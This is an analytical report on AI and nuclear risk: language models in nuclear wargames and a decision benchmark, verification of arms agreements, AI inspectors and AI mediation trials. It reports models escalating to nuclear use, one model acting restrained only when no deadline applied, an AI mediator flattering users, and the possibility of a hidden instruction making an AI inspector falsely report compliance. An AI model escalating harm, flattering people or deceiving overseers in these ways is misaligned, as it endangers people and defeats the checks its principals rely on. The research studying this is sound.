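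It was a single game, Americans played China, and the China team was not fully separated from the human team's discussions, so the result proves little about deterrence. But it does show why caution is a poor measure of good advice. More usefully, GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human team had not considered. The players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such suggestions. However, GPT-4 did not answer some of the questions in its prompts, which would be a serious failing in a real adviser.

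### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed of these games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

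On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell it was one.

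In 95 per cent of games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, and 76 per cent of games reached the level of threatening a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. The models differed:

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear alerts or threats** | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **Tactical nuclear use** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
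| **Threat of strategic attack** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. One of those times, it had described its planned strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving ground, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at the threshold of tactical use.

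GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents took advantage, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Someone who had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have called it safe. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

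The models made no concessions, which is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes AI will help rivals cooperate. Kennedy and Khrushchev each gave something up to end the Cuban crisis. But Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and every game ended with a winner and a loser. That gave the models little reason to look for an outcome both sides preferred, so the games cannot show whether they would have recognised one. The games do show that the models will go as far as using nuclear weapons to pursue a goal when their instructions make losing sound final.

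### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A few dozen games are too few to show how much the results depend on a prompt's wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead used short questions that could be repeated thousands of times. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to start one. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times per model, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

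In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The "nuclear-option rate" is how often it chose either nuclear option. In the arms control scenarios, it had to choose whether to cooperate with an agreement.

| Model | Nuclear-option rate | Nuclear use only | Same answer in all five runs (escalation) | Declined arms control |
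|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-4.7** | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 72% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 53% |
| **Qwen3** | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 52% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 15% | below 0.01% | 47% | 44% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 69% |
| **Llama 4** | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 48% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 10% | 0% | 47% | 54% |
| **ERNIE 4.5** | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 41% |

Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. GPT-5.2 also played in Payne's games and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of them, but here it almost never recommended nuclear use. A long, scored contest and a one-off request for advice evidently measure different things.

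The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The nuclear-option rate depended more on which country the model advised than on added pressure. It averaged 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be realistic, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the idea of a strategic strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for both GPT and GLM, but had no significant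 effect on the other five models.

The arms control answers are the least reliable part of the results, although they look bad for the idea of AI as a peacemaker. Five of the eight models declined to cooperate more often than not. In the published example, about a ban on nuclear tests, the reason offered for joining is pressure from environmental and health groups, while the reasons against include an advantage for rival states. The choice was also all or nothing. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models took it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions, which is how most governments approach a treaty. Some models were also partly guessing. Llama picked the second answer 65 per cent of the time, although the order was random.

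### From simulated choices to real advice

These figures are not estimates of how often AI would push a real government towards nuclear war. A language model that plays a president is continuing a text, and it was trained on thrillers as well as Cold War strategy. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and Jensen and colleagues do not treat any answer as correct. A ministry would also give its system secret information and special instructions, and would question it repeatedly. There are already newer models than those tested in Payne's games and the benchmark.

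The experiments are more useful for exposing faults that would matter in any setting. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question. If five offices each ask it once, the chance that at least one gets that recommendation is 67 per cent, and officials who want to make a threat can cite it. Asking the question repeatedly and showing leaders all the answers would reveal the inconsistency. Users can also test whether the advice changes when they alter a deadline or the name of a country. These checks do not require agreement about the right answer.

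Simulations can also be useful as practice, where an unpredictable AI does much less harm than it would as an adviser in a crisis. In a later George Mason game, AI played Russia against people representing NATO countries in the Arctic. The organisers concluded in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) that the AI could put effective pressure on human decision-makers.

Some critics think this line of research exaggerates AI's role. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, so AI will never have the role these studies give it. This is a fair objection to treating a model as president, but it does not answer Shanahan's concern, because political leaders depend on information from people or machines.

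### Pledges of human control

Governments have mainly responded by promising that people will stay in charge. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* also lists statements by Russia, India and Pakistan, bringing the total to seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

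The three Western governments promised to involve people in informing a decision as well as making it, which would cover at least some of the warning and analysis that reaches a leader. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision, so a president with three minutes to approve a recommendation based entirely on an AI system's reading of the sensors would still satisfy it. Russia speaks of people playing a decisive role, but has objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it.

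These pledges have no agreed definitions or rules, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting them into practice. CNAS recommends that the United States at least decide for itself exactly when and how people should take part in each nuclear-related process. Verification would be very difficult, because the satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether an officer thought about a warning or merely clicked to accept it.

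These promises were easy to make because most leaders want to control their own nuclear weapons whatever their rivals do. Fear of losing that control in a surprise attack would tempt them to break the promises. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if a strike had killed the leadership, although officers in a bunker still had to act. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less chance to back down. A state with vulnerable weapons could find automation attractive, so protecting second-strike forces may do more to keep people in control than another declaration would.

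### Using worry about AI to restart nuclear talks

In November 2026 Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed using governments' interest in managing the risks of military AI to make progress on nuclear weapons, where talks are stuck. The centre argues that this interest has already produced modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual arms control talks, and that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than either subject does alone. It has started a project to find measures that China, the United States and the other nuclear powers could all accept.

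Perry World House calls the obstacles to agreements on military AI real but often overstated. These obstacles are that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, that states want to keep their freedom while a technology is new, and that private companies build most of it. The speed that matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI into their training and routines, and that takes years. Commercial development also helps, because many of the standards and testing methods are already partly public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement without revealing a secret programme.

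The point about slow absorption is convincing for doctrine and training, but less so for software already in service, which a military can replace without outsiders noticing. Still, the proposal is about how AI is used, so it avoids the warhead counting that makes a three-power treaty so hard. It also fits the dialogue on nuclear risks, including those from AI, that Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen.

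Shared worry is likely to do more to prevent false alarms than to limit submarine detection. Neither side gains if the other's warning system mistakes a cloud for a missile, so rivals could exchange methods for testing such systems, or agree to keep separate sensors and human checks. But a navy that learns to find its rival's submarines gains an advantage it may not want to give up, even if both countries would be safer without it.

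## 2020 to 2026: whether AI makes agreements easier to verify

Rivals who promised to keep people in control of their weapons, or to stop hunting each other's submarines, would want to know whether the other side was complying. In 1963 a dispute over verification prevented a complete ban on nuclear tests. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, so the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

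The United States wanted inspections because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva and accepted one method of telling them apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The scientists recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the network's designer expected it to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

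If one of those events was a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it among 100 events, and seven visits would have a 7 per cent chance. Among 20 events, the chances would be 15 and 35 per cent. Real inspectors would do better because they would start with the most suspicious sites. Even so, cutting the number of unexplained events from 100 to 20 would have helped more than four extra visits.

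Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept; neither came from a calculation. The Americans suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, according to a chronology in TIME. Khrushchev had dropped his opposition to all inspections two months earlier, as Kimball notes, partly because he thought he was accepting an American offer. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces this belief to informal talks, without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean said he had suggested eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets understood two to four. Khrushchev regarded more than three as spying, and in July 1963 he withdrew his offer to allow any.

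By the late 1960s, seismology had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network. Satellites similarly made limits on missiles easier to verify. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but by 1972 each side could count the other's silos from space, and the two sides signed SALT I.

### Why access can prevent an agreement

Rivals in an arms race waste resources they could have saved by agreeing to the same balance of power without racing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this as the same kind of puzzle that Fearon posed about war. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not building a weapon by letting its rival inspect.

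They explain this by the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe to give, no deal is possible, even though both sides would like one.

Surprisingly, the model also implies that if inspections showed perfectly whether each state was complying, and revealed nothing else, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Each would know immediately if its rival began to arm, and could respond at least as well as if it had never signed.

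Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security office that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That is too confident, since the United States had other reasons for wanting him gone.

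A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of protection. The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it.

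In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time. American officials later realised they could not give Soviet inspectors the same freedom. The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed much more limited inspections, including permanent monitoring of one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones.

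The arms races in these case studies account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is clearly important. It is harder to say how often the trade-off was decisive, because a state that is cheating will give the same reason for refusing inspectors as a state that is protecting other secrets.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agreement is worth 15 points to a state that admits inspectors. A state that cheats gains 50 points if the inspectors miss it and loses 100 if they catch it. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 50(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, or 50 − 150*d*, on average. Cheating therefore loses points on average only when *d* is above one-third.

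Access also reduces the state's security. If the loss is 60*d*, where *d* is the chance of detecting cheating, the state will accept a detection chance of at most 15/60, or one-quarter. That is too low to deter cheating, so no deal is possible.

Now suppose a filter hides most of the information irrelevant to the agreement and cuts the cost to 30*d*. The state can then accept a detection chance of up to one-half, so any chance between one-third and one-half will work. Later the rival gets better software and can work out the state's war plans from the same filtered records. If this raises the cost to 90*d*, the state will accept no more than one-sixth, and the deal fails again.

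| Cost of access | Highest detection chance the state accepts | Chance needed to deter cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60*d*** | 25% | Above 33% | No deal |
| **30*d*, with a filter** | 50% | Above 33% | A deal is possible |
| **90*d*, with better analysis** | 17% | Above 33% | No deal |

The example assumes that all detection depends on access. Suppose instead that satellites give a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Access then has to provide only the rest, so the state's loss, even at the highest rate, is 90 × (1/3 − 1/5), or 12 points. Since the agreement is worth 15, a deal is possible again. Software that helps analysts read satellite pictures may therefore make an agreement possible, while the same software used by inspectors could prevent one.

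### Three questions about a monitoring tool

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman extends the theory to new technology by asking whether a state can use a tool without its rival's consent, whether the inspected side can see and limit what the tool collects, and whether the tool makes concealment easier. Concealment makes agreements harder if it hides violations, but easier if it protects secrets unrelated to the agreement.

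The host state can decide where human inspectors go and can confiscate their notes, but it can't stop them from looking around or remembering what they saw. A fixed camera is easier to control because both sides can agree on its direction and resolution. If a device is unfamiliar, the host may assume the worst about what it can record, and the inspecting state might have to reveal its own secrets to explain how the device works.

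| | Use without consent | Host's control over what it collects | Effect on hiding | Vaynman's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small satellites** | Much better coverage | Hardly matters, because they never enter the country | Mixed | Agreements more likely |
| **Drones** | Useful, but the other side may shoot them down | Poor, because they can easily change course | Little direct effect | More likely if used without consent, less likely as part of inspections |
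| **AI** | Faster analysis, with unpredictable errors | Very poor | Easier, through decoys and fake images | Agreements less likely |

The rating for AI depends heavily on control. Even the owner of a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, cannot fully explain how it reaches its answers. A host also cannot know which harmless details will become revealing once a program combines them with many others.

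AI can also be easy to fool. Researchers have made programs misread street signs by putting specially designed stickers on them, and an official at the Pentagon's research agency suggested in 2019 that an enemy might use similar tricks to make a tank look like a delivery truck. States could also publish fake satellite pictures. Experts would probably expose them, but a few days' delay might be enough to hide a weapons test or a military exercise.

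AI has improved greatly since 2021, but this does not clearly overturn the rating. Better models can find more violations but also infer more secrets from the same data. The rating also combines two different uses of AI. A rival will use AI to search satellite images whether or not there is a treaty, so a treaty that relies on this adds little risk of exposing secrets. Using AI in an inspection gives the AI access it would not otherwise have.

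### Inspection from orbit

The most detailed plan for monitoring a country from outside, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), came out three months before New START expired. It proposed keeping the treaty's limits but replacing on-site inspections, which Russia no longer accepted, with satellite photographs that the inspected state would help take.

To check a missile, the inspecting state would choose a silo or a submarine in port and name a time. The host would open the silo door or the submarine's hatches, and a satellite would photograph the inside as it passed overhead. To let the inspecting state count warheads, the host would uncover the front of a missile to show the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads.

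AI would be used most to monitor bombers. Radar satellites would image each air base, and a program would find, classify and count the aircraft in the images. When the sky was clear, the system would direct a satellite with a sharp camera to read a code painted on each bomber. Inspectors would use the codes to check that every aircraft was where it should be.

Warheads in storage are harder to monitor. Here the satellites would compare radar images from successive passes, which can reveal ground movements of a few millimetres. Morić and Korda suggest laying compacted sand or metal chains across the access roads, so that a lorry would leave a trace even if no satellite captured it. Software would alert an inspector to anything unusual.

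It should be fairly easy to train software to recognise bombers, which are large, come in few types and have stood at known bases for decades. Training it to recognise violations is much harder because there are so few examples. It is safer to teach a program what an ordinary week looks like and have people examine anything different. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, describe methods that flag changes at a nuclear site for an analyst. A cheating state could still mislead such a program by sending empty lorries to a warhead store every week for years before loading one.

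Satellites cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so they can establish only the maximum number of warheads a missile might carry. They might also fail to identify an inflatable dummy in a silo, and they could easily miss the transfer of a few warheads. Commercial images that show details as small as 30 centimetres may not reveal whether an open silo holds a missile. American spy satellites can see details of about 10 centimetres, based on a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site that Trump tweeted in 2019.

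Large violations are easier to detect. Korda recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) that open-source researchers discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far beyond the treaty's limits. It reached that judgement without inspections or any of the help that Morić and Korda propose.

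Morić and Korda also argue that their measures would not endanger national security, but Russia may disagree. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack bombers parked at several Russian bases. One target was Dyagilevo, the base Morić and Korda use to show how AI can count aircraft. Ukraine did not need painted codes to find such a well-known base, but a government that has just lost bombers may want to put the rest under a roof.

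Most of the technology for this plan already exists. The United States and Russia would have to agree on the procedures, and they are not negotiating.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Telling a real warhead from a decoy requires a measurement at close range. Radiation emitted by a warhead or passed through it can identify the warhead, but can also reveal how it works, which every nuclear power keeps secret.

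An information barrier is electronics placed between the detector and the inspector. It compares the measurement with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. Britain and Norway have built a prototype together. The host has to be sure that the device does not secretly store the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure that it does not always show green. One solution is to make several identical copies, then let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

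A zero-knowledge check can confirm that two objects are the same without recording or revealing what they are like. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a design for one in 2014. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and a row of detectors counts those that come out. Suppose a real warhead would add 400 counts at one detector and 700 at the next. Before the test, the host secretly loads these detectors with 600 and 300 counts. With a real warhead, every detector in the row finishes at about 1,000, so the inspector sees only a flat line. If the host has substituted a fake, different numbers of neutrons get through and the line is uneven.

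The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, it has to prepare two sets, and the inspector decides which to use on the warhead under test and which on a reference warhead that both sides know is real. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will use it on the reference warhead and expose the cheating. The chance of cheating undetected five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

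In 2016 a team tested the method on blocks of steel and aluminium and detected changes in their arrangement. No treaty uses the method yet. Inspectors would also need a trustworthy reference warhead, perhaps from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, where a state is unlikely to keep fakes. AI has little to add here because the measurement is physically designed not to reveal the warhead's design.

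States could start with the simpler task of confirming that a store contains no warheads, which doesn't require inspectors to see one. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes that the United States and Russia inspect two to five pairs of stores that should contain no warheads. The host could cover sensitive items, and inspectors would have twelve hours to check with radiation detectors that nothing under the covers was nuclear.

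### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could avoid the trade-off by examining everything and revealing only whether a state is complying. But rivals have struggled to find a third party they both trust. In Iraq, for example, the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspections.

An AI system might do the work of a human inspector. Two states could agree on a program and install it on an isolated computer at the host's military headquarters. The host would give it maintenance records, movement orders and camera footage. The program would check whether these were consistent with the treaty and report the result in one word. The host would then erase the program, so that it kept none of the information a human inspector would remember.

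Both states would first have to trust the program. A language model consists of billions of numbers that no one can fully interpret, so neither side could rule out a hidden instruction to falsely report compliance. Picking one of several copies at random would stop the host from substituting its own program, but it would not help if all the copies had the same flaw.

The host would also control the evidence. A capable model might detect that fuel deliveries did not match the recorded flights, but a careful government could falsify both records. The program would need some information the host could not alter, such as data from sealed sensors or the results of occasional visits.

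Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if the inspecting state chooses the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one location from about a million. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

A government would also find it hard to act on an AI program's verdict alone. If it accused a rival of cheating, it would have to persuade its allies and its own legislature, and few of them would be convinced without supporting evidence. Satellite photographs are much more useful for persuading them, especially commercial ones that anybody can examine.

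For these reasons, AI inspectors are much further from use than satellite monitoring. They are still worth developing, because a trustworthy one would come close to meeting the conditions under which a deal is always possible. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A modest first step would be to run a program on old inspection records that both governments already have and check whether its results match the inspectors' conclusions.

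### How better monitoring can increase the demand for certainty

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. He imagines a treaty requiring the United States and China to declare very large AI training runs and allow monitoring of them. Even a simple record of when chips were busy could reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, or how quickly a country could switch its computers to military work. A state would also have to consider what its rival might later learn from stored records using future software.

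A state that fears spying provides less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use this uncertainty to demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI could speed up this cycle by making every record more revealing.

Daley's account of the demand for certainty draws on Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that technical evidence can show how likely inspectors are to miss a violation, but it cannot determine when verification is "adequate", because politicians have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

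In the test-ban debate, for example, opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Supporters replied that it would be hard to dig the cavity and contain the explosion without anyone noticing. Both sides had a point, and no measurement could have settled whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

This can ruin a deal that would otherwise work. In the worked example, the filter made an agreement possible with a detection chance of just over one-third. If the inspecting state's legislature insists on 60 per cent, the other state will lose 30 × 0.6, or 18 points, by granting access and gain only 15 from the agreement.

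The later history of the test ban supports Gallagher. Seismologists met the 1963 American standard for verification within a few years, but governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996, and the treaty has never entered into force. Many American defence officials had wanted to continue testing all along, and doubts about verification gave them a respectable argument against a ban.

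The cycle Daley describes is not inevitable. In the 1980s the United States reduced its demands once it considered having Soviet inspectors in American factories. Baker found that the strongest systems for monitoring civil nuclear programmes, missile limits and test bans have had no known major failures, and that they detected the few serious violations states are known to have attempted. The cycle should be weaker for missile silos, which satellites can count, than for stored warheads or AI training.

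Daley recommends that rivals measure how much a monitoring system reveals beyond compliance and let the inspected side check the data the system collects. He also wants them to jointly test ways of cheating before either side commits to a position, so that opponents cannot keep inventing new objections. An international group of scientists spent twenty years on similar work for the test ban. AI changes too quickly for that, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that governments or independent experts could begin before there is a treaty to negotiate.

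## 2020 to 2026: AI that helps parties reach and keep agreements

Rivals who can verify a treaty still have to agree on its terms, and then keep to them even when one side would gain by leaving. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a field of research on such problems in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The paper defines cooperative AI as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to become jointly better off. It divides the skills this takes into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions.

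The division is useful because a tool that helps with one skill may not help with another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side already knows everything it needs to, so better understanding and communication would not help, but a conditional commitment would. If one state could bind itself to show restraint if and only if its rival did, the rival would get 3 points for restraint and 1 for arming, so it would choose restraint.

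In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which outlines designs for tools of this kind. The first is AI facilitation, in which a system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately and redrafts a proposal until they can accept it. For negotiation, each party would brief an AI delegate to bargain on its behalf, and the delegates would talk through a neutral AI mediator. An AI arbitrator would settle disputes about existing agreements, and could release money the parties had set aside as a guarantee. Forethought considers facilitation feasible now. It thinks high-stakes negotiation needs better security than anyone can provide today, and that no AI arbitrator is yet neutral enough for the full version of this arbitration.

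### How an AI mediator works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it a caucus mediator, meaning one that hears each person privately before proposing anything to the group. It works like this:

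1. About five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The people rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces a revised set, and they vote again.

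The vote-counting method favours compromise. Suppose that, of five people, two rank draft A first, two rank draft C first, and one ranks draft B first, and the four who didn't rank B first all rank it second. Three people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins although only one person ranked it first. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. When Tessler and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, they found that this simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

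Human mediators sometimes work in a similar way, though the Habermas Machine writes a draft in seconds. At Camp David in 1978, American officials wrote a single draft agreement for Egypt and Israel, collected each side's criticisms, and revised it some 23 times in 13 days.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators, mostly in groups of six. One member of each group was chosen at random to mediate, given some training and promised a bonus for statements the group liked. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after allowing for length. This test did not include a round of criticism for either the machine's or the mediators' statements. In other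 groups, people preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one about two-thirds of the time.

Groups were also less divided after using the machine, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. However, people can endorse a statement about the voting age without giving anything up or committing to anything, whereas a government that endorses a limit on its missiles has to give some up.

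### Mediation trials since 2024

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested human and AI mediators in a simulated dispute. A buyer thinks an online shop has sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The 164 participants each played the seller, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. Some participants had no mediator, some had a human mediator with no professional training, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5 as the mediator. Before starting, participants divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each mattered to them, and they could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they had prioritized.

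| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disputes** | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| **Ended without a deal** | 47% | 54% | 58% |

With so few disputes in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size. However, sellers did become calmer after the AI spoke, with the negative emotion in their messages falling from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators had no significant effect. But another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's.

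Hale and Gratch also asked whether the AI helped the two sides find trades, such as a refund in return for deleting a review. When the sides cared about different things, and so had more to trade, their combined score was higher with the AI than with a human mediator. For each standard deviation of extra room for trades, the AI's advantage grew by 0.37 standard deviations. This result was only marginally significant, as chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong in about one trial in 18 (p = 0.056). The effect is plausible, though, because the AI suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators.

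An AI mediator can also make people less flexible before talks begin. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute with imaginary flatmates by talking for about ten minutes to either an AI system or a professional mediator. Both raised the students' trust and confidence in a good outcome by similar amounts, and the AI was better at working out what the students wanted. But 37 per cent of the AI's messages contained praise or agreement, against 19 per cent of the professionals'. On a five-point scale, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before, while those who had talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important.

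New instructions to the AI cut the flattery to 17 per cent. The groups were too small to establish that flattery caused the hardening, but the risk is serious for a leader who already hears mostly agreement.

None of these trials recruited diplomats, but United Nations mediators have used simpler software in real conflicts. In 2020 they consulted hundreds of Yemenis and Libyans through Remesh, a program that lets a large group answer questions at the same time and react to one another's answers. Remesh helped the mediators learn what the public wanted, but it did not propose terms to the warring armies.

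### What a mediator cannot find out

Fearon argued that states hide or exaggerate what they know because it helps them bargain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that there is a limit to what any mediator can do about this, even one who hears each side in private. The paper considers a seller with one object and a single buyer, each of whom knows only what the object is worth to themselves. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no voluntary scheme can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider puts in money. The proof covers every set of rules, including any that an AI system might invent.

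In an arms control version, one state might close a missile base in return for payment. Suppose keeping the base is worth between 0 and 1 to its owner, closing it is worth between 0 and 1 to the rival, and every value is equally likely. If the true values are 0.4 and 0.6, any price between them would suit both states. But the owner has a reason to claim a value above 0.4, and the rival a value below 0.6.

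In one simple scheme, each side names a price. If the rival offers at least as much as the owner demands, they settle halfway between. The owner's best strategy is to demand two-thirds of its true value plus one-quarter, and the rival's best reply is to offer two-thirds of its true value plus one-twelfth. Here the owner demands about 0.52 and the rival offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal that would have benefited both. Under these strategies, they agree only when the rival's true value exceeds the owner's by at least one-quarter. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary scheme without a subsidy does better on average.

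The loss is moderate. If *g* is the gap between the two values, making every worthwhile deal would bring an average gain of

∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6.

The best scheme starts at one-quarter instead of zero and yields a gain of 9/64, about 84 per cent of what is possible. It misses seven of every sixteen worthwhile deals, but these are the ones that would benefit the parties least.

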